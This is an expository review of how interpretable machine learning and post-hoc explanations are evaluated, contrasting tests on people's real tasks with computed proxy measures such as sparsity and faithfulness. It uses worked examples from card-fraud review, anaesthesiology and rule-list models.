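# Application-grounded and proxy-based evaluation of interpretable machine learning

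## What it means to test interpretability

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain a model, or to present it in understandable terms, to a human. Several later surveys have kept this definition. Researchers have described many models and methods as interpretable, but they disagree about how to test such claims. Some give people a task along with the model or its explanation, and measure how well they do the task. Others compute a score that needs no participants, such as the number of features or rules the model uses. Still others accept computed scores once someone has checked them against what people can do.

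### A model that flags card fraud

Card fraud detection is a convenient example because a model and people share the work. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, describe one large online merchant's system. For each payment, the merchant has facts such as the billing and shipping addresses, the items in the basket, the location of the buyer's internet connection, the type of device and the history of the card. These facts, coded as numbers or categories, are the model's *features*, which it turns into a risk score between 0 and 1,000. Before the model is used, a training algorithm adjusts its internal settings until its scores fit past payments that the merchant knows to be legitimate or fraudulent.

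The merchant automatically approves payments that score under 500 (82.1% of all payments) and rejects those above 617 (another 3.2%). Most of the rest go to a fraud analyst, who can approve the payment, block it, or pass it to a senior colleague for a slower and more expensive check.

This merchant's model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of questions about the features. Random forests are a *model class*, a family of models with the same form. Other classes include linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, and rule lists, which apply a chain of if-then statements in order. Nobody can follow a payment through a large forest by hand, and researchers call a model like that a black box.

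One remedy is to use a model that people can read. Suppose the merchant replaced the forest with a linear model,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is a feature and each w its weight. If all but six of the weights are zero, an analyst can check the score with a pencil. The model is then *sparse*. Sparsity means how few parts a model or explanation uses, whether those parts are features, rules, the leaves of a tree or the active units of a network.

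The other remedy keeps the forest and adds a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. A common kind, *feature attribution*, scores each feature's influence on one prediction. An analyst reviewing a payment scored 580 might see that the shipping address raised the score and the card's long history lowered it. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) showed professional fraud analysts explanations from three popular methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter.

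A model's class is not enough to establish that the model is interpretable, although Jesus and colleagues note that earlier work often treated sparse linear models, decision trees and rule lists as interpretable by nature. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) suggests that a model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person can take the input and the model's settings and work through every calculation in reasonable time. He calls this simulatability. By that standard, a sparse linear model is more transparent than a dense one, but a linear model with thousands of features fails, and a very deep tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

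### Why accuracy is not enough

Testing a fraud model's accuracy is routine. The merchant holds back some past payments from training, has the model score them, and compares the scores with what turned out to be fraud. There are no such recorded outcomes for checking whether a model is understandable. In the workshop talk *Why Interpretability*, Doshi-Velez compared wanting interpretability to wanting "good predictions". Both wishes are reasonable but too vague to test until someone breaks them into concrete needs. Researchers did that long ago for predictions, with measures such as average performance on held-back data or the share of true cases a model catches.

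Doshi-Velez and Kim begin with cases where nobody needs an explanation. Ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance systems all run without giving one. An explanation is unnecessary either because a bad result has no serious consequences, or because engineers have studied and validated the problem so thoroughly that people trust the system even though it is imperfect.

They argue that the need for interpretability comes from *incompleteness* in how people formulate the problem, when the objective a system optimises leaves out something they want from it. Safety can't be fully specified because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Similarly, a lender may want fair decisions on loans without being able to write down everything that fairness rules out, and the data may carry a bias that nobody thought to look for. Sometimes the objective is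 a stand-in for the real goal, as when a clinical system optimises cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. Scientists who want knowledge from a model can't give it a complete definition of knowledge. Even two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, can conflict in ways that require case-by-case judgement.

Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, but they can't quantify the error caused by an incomplete problem statement, because the missing part appears nowhere in the formula. For example, the fraud model could learn to treat every buyer from one district as suspect and still appear highly accurate. If the merchant had foreseen this problem, they could have tested for it directly, without needing an explanation. Explanations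 are useful because they give people a chance to notice problems nobody foresaw.

Lipton had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. He wrote that people ask for interpretability when the formal training objective does not capture the real consequences of using the model. His example is hiring, where an employer wants productivity, ethics and legality but can usually optimise only productivity directly.

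The argument also applies to formulas that score explanations. If an explanation is meant to expose what a formula left out, a formula for scoring explanations may leave it out too. Doshi-Velez and Kim do not draw this conclusion, and they accept such formulas under certain conditions.

### From two habits to three levels

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim described two common ways researchers supported claims of interpretability. Some showed that a system was useful in an application, or in a simplified version of one, and concluded that it must be somehow interpretable. Others declared a model class, such as sparse linear models, to be interpretable and then presented an algorithm that found better models within that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that both approaches relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

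They thought this habit had some merit, because people are the right judges of what people understand, and a claim that looks reasonable to them has passed a first test. But the habit leaves questions open. Are all rule lists equally interpretable, even one with four hundred rules? How should we compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes, which are typical examples it compares with each new case? Do a fraud analyst with a queue of payments and a regulator with a month to review a model need the same kind of interpretability? To make such questions answerable, they sorted evaluations into three levels.

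*Application-grounded evaluation* tests explanations in the real task. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose a certain disease, researchers have doctors use it to diagnose patients and record whether their diagnoses improve. For a homework-hint system, they measure how students score on a later test. The participants are experts in the domain, though they may do a shortened or partial version of the task to save time. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask for a comparison with a demanding baseline, which is how much people gain from explanations written by other humans.

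In the fraud case, analysts would review real payments with and without explanations. Analysts who see a risk score and an explanation may outperform analysts who see neither just because the score is informative. Jesus and colleagues therefore use three stages: the payment data alone, the data with the score, and the data with both the score and an explanation. Comparing the last two gives the *incremental effect*, the change in performance due to the explanation.

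*Human-grounded evaluation* keeps the people and simplifies the task. The participants can be laypeople, who are cheaper and easier to recruit than fraud analysts. The simplification also gives researchers control, for example over time pressure or the difficulty of the material. It suits general questions, such as which form of explanation people grasp fastest. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three designs:

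- In *binary forced choice*, a participant sees two explanations and picks the better one. For the payment at 580, that might mean choosing between a list of attribution scores and a short rule.
- In *forward simulation*, a participant sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. The right answer is whatever the model said, even if the model was wrong. A participant who predicts "high risk" for an honest payment that the model flagged has answered correctly.
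- In *counterfactual simulation*, a participant sees the input, the output and the explanation, and says what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Would the model clear this payment if the goods were going to the billing address?

Forced choice measures which explanation people prefer, and people can prefer an explanation that teaches them nothing about the model. In the two simulation designs, participants' answers can be scored as right or wrong.

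*Functionally-grounded evaluation* uses no participants. Researchers instead compute a formal measure that stands in for the quality of the explanation. Someone with a new algorithm for rule lists might show that it matches an older algorithm's accuracy on past payments with eight rules instead of twenty. Such tests are quick and cheap, and they don't need the approvals that experiments on people require. The difficulty is choosing the measure. Once it is fixed, researchers have an optimisation problem, often a hard one. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate when the model class or the measure has already been validated, for instance through human-grounded experiments. They also allow it for methods that are still immature and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. In their account, researchers who claim an improvement because a model is sparser are assuming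 that someone has run the experiments showing that sparsity matters.

They wanted the kind of evidence to match the kind of claim. Authors who say their method helps in a particular application should test it there, or with people on a closely related task, while authors who claim only to optimise a model class better can rely on computed measures. They also proposed research to link the levels of evaluation, so that results from the simpler tests could help predict results from the more demanding ones.

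### One phrase, several meanings

The three labels are widely used, but the terms around them vary in meaning, and "proxy task" causes the most confusion. Doshi-Velez and Kim use it for the level of evaluation without people, under the heading "No humans, proxy tasks", and *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) does the same. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, use it for a task in which people predict what the AI will decide, which they note is closer to human-grounded evaluation. Amarasinghe and colleagues likewise call forward simulation a proxy task, and Jesus and colleagues use "proxy" for both computed measures and simplified human tasks. The sentence "proxy tasks are misleading" could therefore be a criticism of sparsity counts or of experiments on hundreds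 of people. It is clearer to call the stand-in that people perform a *simplified task* and the computed stand-in a *proxy measure*.

The meaning of "application-grounded" also varies. In the loosest sense, it covers any test of usefulness to people, which is roughly the first of the two habits from 2017. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, goes further and puts laypeople and experts in a single human-grounded category, separate from automatic metrics. Amarasinghe and colleagues use the strictest sense, which requires the real task with measures of success that reflect the organisation's goals, real data, the real users, and an experiment large and careful enough to isolate the incremental effect. Buçinca and colleagues fall somewhere between, requiring the intended users to do the intended task but not requiring those users to be experts. The field broadly divides evaluations into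 those that involve people and those that compute scores, and a small part of the work involving people is application-grounded in the strict sense.

Computed scores also stand in for different things. A count of rules is a guess at how easily a person will follow them. Other scores are meant to measure *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model. Suppose an attribution method ranks the shipping address as the feature that did most to raise a payment's score to 580. A researcher can mask the address, run the model again and see how far the score moves. If it stays at 580, the explanation is suspect. Many tests mask features one by one in the order the method ranks them, then compare the result with masking them in a random order.

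Faithfulness is separate from *plausibility*, or how convincing an explanation seems to people. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two and gives an example from image recognition. Some heatmaps that are supposed to show which parts of a picture drove a classification look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and has no connection to the model. A viewer may still find the outline of the object convincing. An explanation can also look absurd, either because the method is broken or because the method is accurate and the model is relying on something absurd. A person can't tell which by looking at the explanation, but a computed test may help.

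### How often researchers test with people

Computed scores are far more common than experiments with people, though the size of the gap depends on who counted and how.

Nauta and colleagues read 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. More than half (58%) included some form of quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a user study. Of the papers with user studies, 23% recruited domain experts, or about 5% of all the papers. Nauta and colleagues count these studies as application-grounded.

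Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cover 617 more recent papers from the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, mainly from 2023 and 2024. Of these, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 11% claimed a user study, and another 4% claimed to simulate one. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, coded the papers by answering twenty yes-or-no questions about what each one claimed. The researchers answered a random sample of 25 of these questions by hand and agreed with the model on 22 (88%). This check is weak because it covers little more than one answer for each kind of question, and it doesn't establish the accuracy of the user-study figure in particular. Still, the user-study share stayed between 9% and 11% at every conference they examined, and a fair amount of miscoding would not close the gap between 56% and 11%.

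The fall from 22% to 11% may reflect the choice of conferences rather than a loss of interest in user studies. Nauta and colleagues drew on a wider range of conferences, and when Moshkovitz and colleagues ran the same analysis on 2025 papers from a computer vision conference and a computational linguistics conference, the figures for user studies were 19% and 20%.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure, 0.7%, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases that suggested human testing. The researchers read those, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had tested their method with people.

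This is almost certainly too low an estimate for the whole field, because a paper can report an experiment without mentioning it in the abstract. The search terms also paired words such as "user" and "human" with "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not with "study", so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to just 7%, but the counts from the leading conferences are higher than that. It may be more telling that, of the 237 relevant papers whose abstracts did use the language of human testing, 109 had not tested their method with anyone. Of the 128 that had, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts.

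The 5% from Nauta and colleagues is the closest we have to a count of application-grounded evaluation in the strict sense. It is generous, because it includes experiments whether or not they isolated the effect of the explanation. Reviews of narrower areas also find such evaluation scarce. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) say that researchers on language models rarely do it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as rare for attribution methods, though often the evidence most relevant to a decision.

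People who use these methods also seem to lack ways to test them. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with post-hoc explanations, about 70% of them in universities. When asked what difficulties they had met, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Only four people (11.8%) had run a user study, and 35.3% had used a quantitative metric. Nearly a quarter had either not checked whether their explanations were correct or assumed they were correct because the results matched their expectations. Yet about three quarters said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. The sample is small, and people who liked the tools may have been more likely to respond. The explanations may also have really helped, in ways that none of the respondents had measured.

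## The case for testing explanations on people's tasks

Practitioners who say an explanation helped them may well be right, and the obvious way to find out is to test whether they work better with it than without it. Researchers who favour this kind of test start from what explanations are for. A fraud analyst's job is to block stolen cards without turning away honest customers, not to understand a random forest for its own sake, so an explanation is good if it makes the analyst better at that job. Jesus and colleagues take this view of everyone who makes decisions with a model's help, including judges and doctors. They think researchers should measure those decisions, because an explanation can be faithful, stable and easy to read without improving them.

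Suh and colleagues compare an explanation to a signal. Nobody can claim that a signal got through without checking with the recipient. Some of the papers they read skipped this check on the grounds that the method was explainable by design, and others because its output was short or in plain language. But even a short text in a reader's own language can be baffling. Having experts help design the method isn't enough either, because they can badly overestimate how well they understand the method. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) cites a growing number of studies in which doctors and teachers could not act on the explanations they received.

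### Defining interpretability by behaviour

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, argue that interpretability is a latent property, which nobody can set or measure directly. Researchers can change things that may affect it, such as the number of features, whether people can see the model's weights, or the screen layout. They can also measure things that it may affect, such as how well people predict the model's output or catch its mistakes. They write that what counts as interpretable should be "defined by user behavior, not by what appeals to the modeler's ...". On this view, sparsity is a possible cause of interpretability, so a researcher who only counts features is assuming that having fewer of them makes the model more interpretable.

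In one set of experiments, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden, which made four groups. A fifth group had no model. Both models gave the same rounded prediction for the chosen apartments, so any difference in behaviour between the four groups had to come from how the model looked. People could best predict the output of the two-feature model with visible weights, but they made no better use of its advice. A claim that a model is "interpretable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the model should help people do better.

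This fits Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that the evidence should match the claim. They borrow it from the rest of machine learning, where researchers show that a game-playing program can beat a human player but test a general learning method on many standard datasets.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, put the argument in mathematical form. Let R(V) be the average score of an ideal decision-maker who has information V, knows exactly how it relates to the outcome, and always picks the best action. Write X for the features, Ŷ for the model's prediction and Z for the explanation. A program computes Z from X and Ŷ, so Z can't contain anything about the payment that X and Ŷ lack, and

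R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

An ideal analyst would gain nothing from any explanation. Real analysts might gain a lot, because they overlook things in the data or weigh them badly. So anyone who says that an explanation helps is making a claim about where people fall short, and no amount of work on the model alone can establish that. Guo and colleagues define the *behavioural value* of an explanation as

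Δ = B(X, Ŷ, Z) − B(X, Ŷ),

where B is the average score of real people's decisions. This is the incremental effect, and it can be negative.

### Four requirements for a study

Amarasinghe and colleagues ask that evaluations use the real task, real data, real users and sound inference. Their fraud experiment, which used the same merchant, analysts and explanation methods as the earlier one by Jesus and colleagues, illustrates what each requires.

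To reproduce the real task, the researchers let the analysts pass a payment to a senior colleague, which the earlier experiment had not allowed. They also needed a measure of success that reflected the merchant's goals. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but the merchant loses far more money from some than from others, so they used past payments and conversations with the analysts to assign a monetary cost to each kind of mistake.

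Approving a fraudulent payment costs three times its value, because the merchant loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. Blocking an honest payment costs 0.8 times its value. The researchers assume a 50% chance that the merchant loses the sale and a 10% chance that it loses the customer, whose later purchases would be worth three times the payment (0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8). Approving an honest payment brings in four times its value, counting later purchases. The outcome measure, *percent dollar regret*, is the money lost through wrong decisions divided by the money that perfect decisions would have brought in.

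Suppose two analysts each review ten payments of $100, two of which are fraudulent. One analyst approves one of the frauds and blocks one honest payment. The other catches both frauds but blocks two honest payments. Both are right eight times out of ten, so a study that measured only accuracy would score them equally. But the first loses $380 of a possible $3,200, or about 12%, and the second loses $160, or 5%.

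The prices are rough. The researchers chose 50% for the lost sale because they could not estimate it from their data. They also recorded the time per decision, since analysts have to be fast as well as right, and added ten minutes for every payment passed to a senior colleague. These measures still don't account for managers' changing priorities, which the analysts said afterwards depend on the client and the time of year.

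Testing on real data means keeping the messiness and proportions of the real setting. About 15% of the payments in this experiment were fraudulent, as in the merchant's records, whereas Jesus and colleagues had raised the share to 50%. Analysts who expect fraud to be fairly rare may do worse when half the payments they see are fraudulent.

The real users were three professional fraud analysts, the only ones the organisation had for this work. Expert users can tell when an explanation conflicts with what they know. The system also has to beat their unaided performance, and testing with laypeople would set that baseline too low.

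Sound inference depends on the choice of comparisons, the number of decisions and the statistical analysis. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, also recommends preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. This makes it harder to search the results for a favourable finding. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues preregistered their apartment experiments.

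### Adding information in stages

The comparisons depend on what each group, or *arm*, of the experiment sees. The table adds a fourth arm, with a sham explanation, to the three stages Jesus and colleagues used.

| Arm | What people see | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | The case itself | The starting point |
| Score | The case and the model's score | With data only: the effect of the score |
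| Explanation | The case, the score and an explanation | With score: the incremental effect |
| Sham | The case, the score and an explanation with no useful content | With explanation: the effect of the content |

Ideally, researchers assign many people to the arms at random. Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts, so they randomly assigned payments to the arms instead, and every analyst worked through all the arms in sequence. A difference between an early arm and a late one could therefore be due to practice. The real explanations also came before the sham ones, and the analysts may have learned along the way to ignore explanations altogether.

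Researchers can also reveal information in steps within a single case. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) describes a procedure in which participants make a guess, see the model's prediction and reconsider, then see the explanation and give a final answer. This tracks the explanation's effect on each decision. But giving three answers per case is tiring, and people who have answered twice may be reluctant to change their minds. The paper also recommends putting experts under time pressure, because experts with unlimited time may do so well alone that a model has little to add.

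### The anaesthesiologists and the missing arm

A well-known medical study had no score-only arm. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes Prescience, a system that predicts hypoxaemia, a dangerous drop in blood oxygen. The researchers developed it with records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. Prescience displays each risk estimate with the factors that raised or lowered it, such as the patient's weight or the volume of each breath.

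Five practising anaesthesiologists watched replays of recorded operations and estimated the risk of hypoxaemia. They judged whether it would occur at any point during the operation in 198 cases, before the operation began, and whether it would occur in the next five minutes in another 523. Each doctor had Prescience's help on about half the cases and worked unaided on the rest, so nobody saw the same case twice.

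The researchers scored the estimates by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with hypoxaemia gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5. With Prescience, the doctors' AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.76 on the first task and from 0.66 to 0.78 on the second, and both gains were highly significant. Prescience alone reached 0.83 and 0.81.

This is good evidence that the system as a whole helped doctors predict hypoxaemia, and a hospital deciding whether to install it would want to know that. But as Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, it is no evidence that the explanations helped. The aided doctors received the risk estimate and the explanation together. Let S be the AUC they would have reached on the second task with the risk estimate alone. The total gain splits into two parts:

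0.78 − 0.66 = (S − 0.66) + (0.78 − S).

The first bracket is the effect of the risk estimate, and the second is the additional effect of the explanation. Nobody measured S. If it was 0.72, the explanations added 0.06. If it was 0.78, they added nothing. If the doctors would have just copied the model's number, S would have been 0.81, and the explanations lowered their performance by 0.03. Testing more doctors on more cases would have made the estimates of 0.66 and 0.78 more precise, but it would not have measured S.

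Lundberg and colleagues found that when the aided doctors moved away from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The doctors may therefore have gained mainly by deferring to the model, though the explanations may have persuaded them to defer.

Lundberg and colleagues also argue that explanations are useful because a doctor who knows why the risk is high can do something about it. An anaesthesiologist can correct low breath volume, for instance. This is plausible, but the experiment measured forecasts. To test it, researchers would have to let doctors act and then count the episodes of hypoxaemia, and Lundberg and colleagues call for trials during live operations. Nine years later, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) reports that the field still has no standard way to evaluate explanations and that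 hospitals have largely not adopted such models.

New studies still sometimes omit the arm that shows a prediction without an explanation. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which uses AI models in place of human participants, compares a control arm that has no prediction with arms that have both a prediction and an explanation. The paper acknowledges that this comparison can't separate the explanation's effect from the prediction's.

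### Sham explanations and human ones

Even a score-only arm doesn't show that the content of an explanation matters. People may think harder because there is something extra on the screen, or trust a prediction more because it comes with reasons of any kind. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment in which people were more willing to grant a request that came with a justification, even a meaningless one. The survey found that most studies compared explanations with no explanation. It discusses a proposal to compare them with *placebic* explanations instead, which look like explanations but tell people nothing useful.

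Amarasinghe and colleagues used two kinds of sham explanation. One listed features picked at random, and the other listed features with no plausible connection to fraud, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of the buyer's IP address.

Adding a sham explanation as a control can considerably change how a result is interpreted. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that LIME rated as influential raised accuracy by 10 percentage points over no explanation, while highlighting random words raised it by 7. The uncertainty ranges overlap (7 to 13 points for LIME and 3 to 10 for random words), so the content of the LIME explanation may have contributed about three of the 10 points that would otherwise have been attributed to it, or none.

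Empty, or "placebic", explanations can also do harm. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which they made people agree more with an AI classifier or trust it when they shouldn't have. Questionnaires are a poor way to detect this problem. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), useful explanations raised participants' scores on the task, although the improvement over no explanation was not always statistically significant. Participants' survey answers did not distinguish useful explanations from placebic ones or from no explanation.

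Researchers also have to make sure that the explanation doesn't include facts that the comparison condition lacks. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had language models turn attribution scores and accuracy figures into prose. Because anyone who read the prose would also learn the figures, their main comparison used two conditions that both included the figures, and only one added the prose. Their judges were also language models, so the design is more informative here than the results.

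Doshi-Velez and Kim want human-written explanations as a baseline, at the opposite extreme from sham ones. This baseline helps locate the source of a failure. If human explanations help people with the task and the algorithm's don't, the algorithm has room to improve. If neither helps, explanations of any kind may be of little use for that task.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, included such an arm in experiments with 1,626 people, who judged the sentiment of book and beer reviews or answered law school admission questions. The researchers had noticed that in earlier studies, including the hypoxaemia one, the AI alone did better than people working with it. When that is so, anything that persuades people to defer to the AI will raise their accuracy, whether or not it helps them think. The researchers therefore chose cases on which the AI was about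 as accurate as the participants. They gave the comparison group the AI's confidence as well as its prediction.

People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations added no significant improvement over showing the AI's confidence. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, even the expert-written explanations had roughly zero effect on accuracy on both sets of reviews, so it would be unfair to attribute the lack of improvement there to the explanation algorithm.

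### How many decisions are enough

Real users are scarce, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. Suppose analysts with the score alone are right 80% of the time, and researchers want to detect a rise to 85% with explanations. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance (the *power*) of detecting the rise if it is real. The standard formula for the number of decisions in each arm is

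n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900,

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Halving the difference to be detected would roughly quadruple the number.

Three analysts making 300 decisions each would seem to be enough. But the formula assumes that the decisions are independent, and decisions by one person are not. One analyst may be stricter or more experienced than another, so their decisions tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose the correlation between two decisions by the same analyst is just 0.02. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of decisions by the *design effect*,

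1 + (300 − 1) × 0.02 ≈ 7.

The 900 decisions then provide about as much information as 130 independent ones, so the researchers could reliably detect a rise from 80% only if it reached about 92%.

Asking the same three analysts to work longer barely helps, because their decisions can never provide more information than 3 / 0.02 = 150 independent ones, however many they make. Adding analysts would help a great deal. With 30 decisions each, the design effect falls to 1.58, and 48 analysts per arm would be enough.

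This calculation applies when each arm has its own analysts. If the same analysts work in every arm, as in the fraud experiments, consistent differences in their skill largely cancel out, and the loss is smaller. But explanations may still help one analyst and hinder another, and we can't learn much from three people about how analysts in general would respond.

Jesus and colleagues planned for much larger effects. They chose 300 payments for each explanation method, 100 per analyst, to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 15 percentage points. Their study might easily have missed a gain of five points, which could be worth a lot to a merchant.

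### The costs, and the reply to them

Supporters of task-based testing admit that it is expensive, since experts' time costs money. Suh and colleagues note that experts who have no part in building the tool are especially hard to recruit. Studies on people also usually need ethics approval. Lundberg and colleagues needed approval even to use recorded operations, and a live trial would also put patients at risk.

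The result of a test on people's tasks also applies only to the setting tested. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that they tested one kind of model in one domain, and that doctors or data scientists might behave differently from their participants. Amarasinghe and colleagues tested only feature attributions, on payments the model was already unsure about. Their analysts had little time with each method and no feedback on their mistakes, so they might have learned to use the explanations better with more time.

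Supporters of testing on people's tasks reply that a narrow result about the task in question is more useful than a broad result about something else. Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that this sort of evaluation is difficult, but it tests directly what the system is for, so they consider success strong evidence that the system works. Amarasinghe and colleagues add that cheap tests can do harm if they lead organisations to deploy explanations that don't help. These arguments are convincing when someone claims that an explanation improves a particular job, but less so when a researcher has to choose which of fifty versions of a method to show the experts.

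Researchers can at least avoid spending experts' time on tasks where no explanation could make much difference. Guo and colleagues suggest first using existing data to calculate how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with the facts of each case than by treating every case alike. In their example of deciding which patients need a biopsy, the gain was about a quarter of the baseline score, which leaves room for an explanation to help. They then recommend a pilot without explanations to see how much of that gain people already achieve. For the book and beer reviews, researchers could have used such a check to predict that explanations would add little, though Guo and colleagues ran it after the results were in.

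## The case for measuring a proxy

A program can score fifty versions of a method on the same past payments, which is more than a researcher could ask three fraud analysts to try. Anyone who runs that program on the same data will get the same scores, so readers can compare results across papers. Results from experiments with people are harder to compare. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, notes that participants' expertise can confound the results. An explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to an expert in the model's subject, and vice versa.

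Computed scores can also rule out poor methods before people spend time testing them. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, describe their tests as a "pre-check" before more expensive evaluation with people. They pasted objects such as dogs into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms, and trained a model to name the scene. Removing the objects did not lower the model's accuracy. If an attribution method still rates the dog as more important than the patch of bedroom it covers, there is little point in testing the method with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim also point out that a computed score may be the only option when a trial would be unethical.

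The biggest advantage of a computed proxy may be that an algorithm can optimise it. A program looking for the best rule list might have to compare millions of candidates, more than any panel of readers could rate. Sparsity is the best-developed example of a proxy used this way.

### Size as a target

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, specific to its domain, that make it easier for people to understand. In the simplest case, an algorithm searches a model class for the model that minimises

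loss + λ × size.

The loss measures the model's errors, often as the share of training cases it gets wrong. The researcher chooses λ (lambda), the penalty for each additional part. Researchers can also impose hard limits that apply however accurate a model is. What counts as a part depends on the model class.

| Model class | What size usually counts | What researchers may also restrict |
|---|---|---|
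| Linear model | Non-zero coefficients (weights) | The direction of a feature's effect |
| Decision tree | Leaves | Depth |
| Rule list | Rules, without the final "otherwise" | Conditions in each rule |
| Decision set | Rules and their conditions | Overlap between rules |
| Point-based risk score | Non-zero terms | Points, to small whole numbers |

These counts don't capture all of a model's complexity. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) gives a list that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts "yes" for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three prior offences, and otherwise "no". Its size is three, but a reader may have to check five conditions. In a rule list, the first rule that fits decides the case.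 Because the rules in a decision set have no order, several may fit the same case, and a researcher may want to penalise that overlap as well as the number of rules.

Papers also differ in how they measure a tree's size. *MurTree* (2020) penalises the number of questions in a tree instead of the number of leaves. Both counts rank trees in the same order, because a tree of yes-or-no questions always has one more leaf than it has questions. Depth can rank them differently, since a tree that is four questions deep can have anywhere from 5 to 16 leaves. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) favours a leaf penalty over a depth limit, because nobody knows the best depth in advance and a tree with fewer leaves is preferable at any depth.

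Risk scores show most clearly what a small model can offer. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one that screens for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops during sleep. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 if it is at least 40, and −6 for being female. A patient with a total above 1 screens positive. A woman of 65 with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 32 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4, so she screens positive. Without the high blood pressure she would score 0 and screen negative. A doctor can work this out in seconds and see which fact made the difference. Both would be much harder if the points were 53.2, 41.1 and −61.8.

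Rudin and colleagues give several reasons for preferring models with few parts. People can keep only about seven things in mind at once, and it is easier to check a small model for typing errors and see what would change its prediction. Staff in some hospitals and courts also have to memorize the model. The figure of seven comes from psychology, not from experiments on decision trees, so it is suggestive at best. Experiments on whether smaller models are easier to use have had less clear results.

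They don't equate sparsity with interpretability. A model that classified photographs from a handful of pixels would be very sparse, but nobody would call it interpretable. They also cite earlier authors who held that people distrust an account of a complex matter if it seems too simple. For a loan decision, they suggest combining several small models, such as one for the length of the credit history and one for past defaults, into a larger one. They claim only that if a measure helps with the problem at hand, it is better to include it than to leave it out.

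### Searching every model at once

A researcher who chooses size as the target can ask whether any model in the class does better, and sometimes get a definite answer. Older decision-tree algorithms can't provide one. They build a tree from the top down, choosing the question that looks best at each step, and then prune it, but they never go back to fix a bad early choice. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) object in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* that the resulting tree may be worse than the best possible one, with no way to tell by how much.

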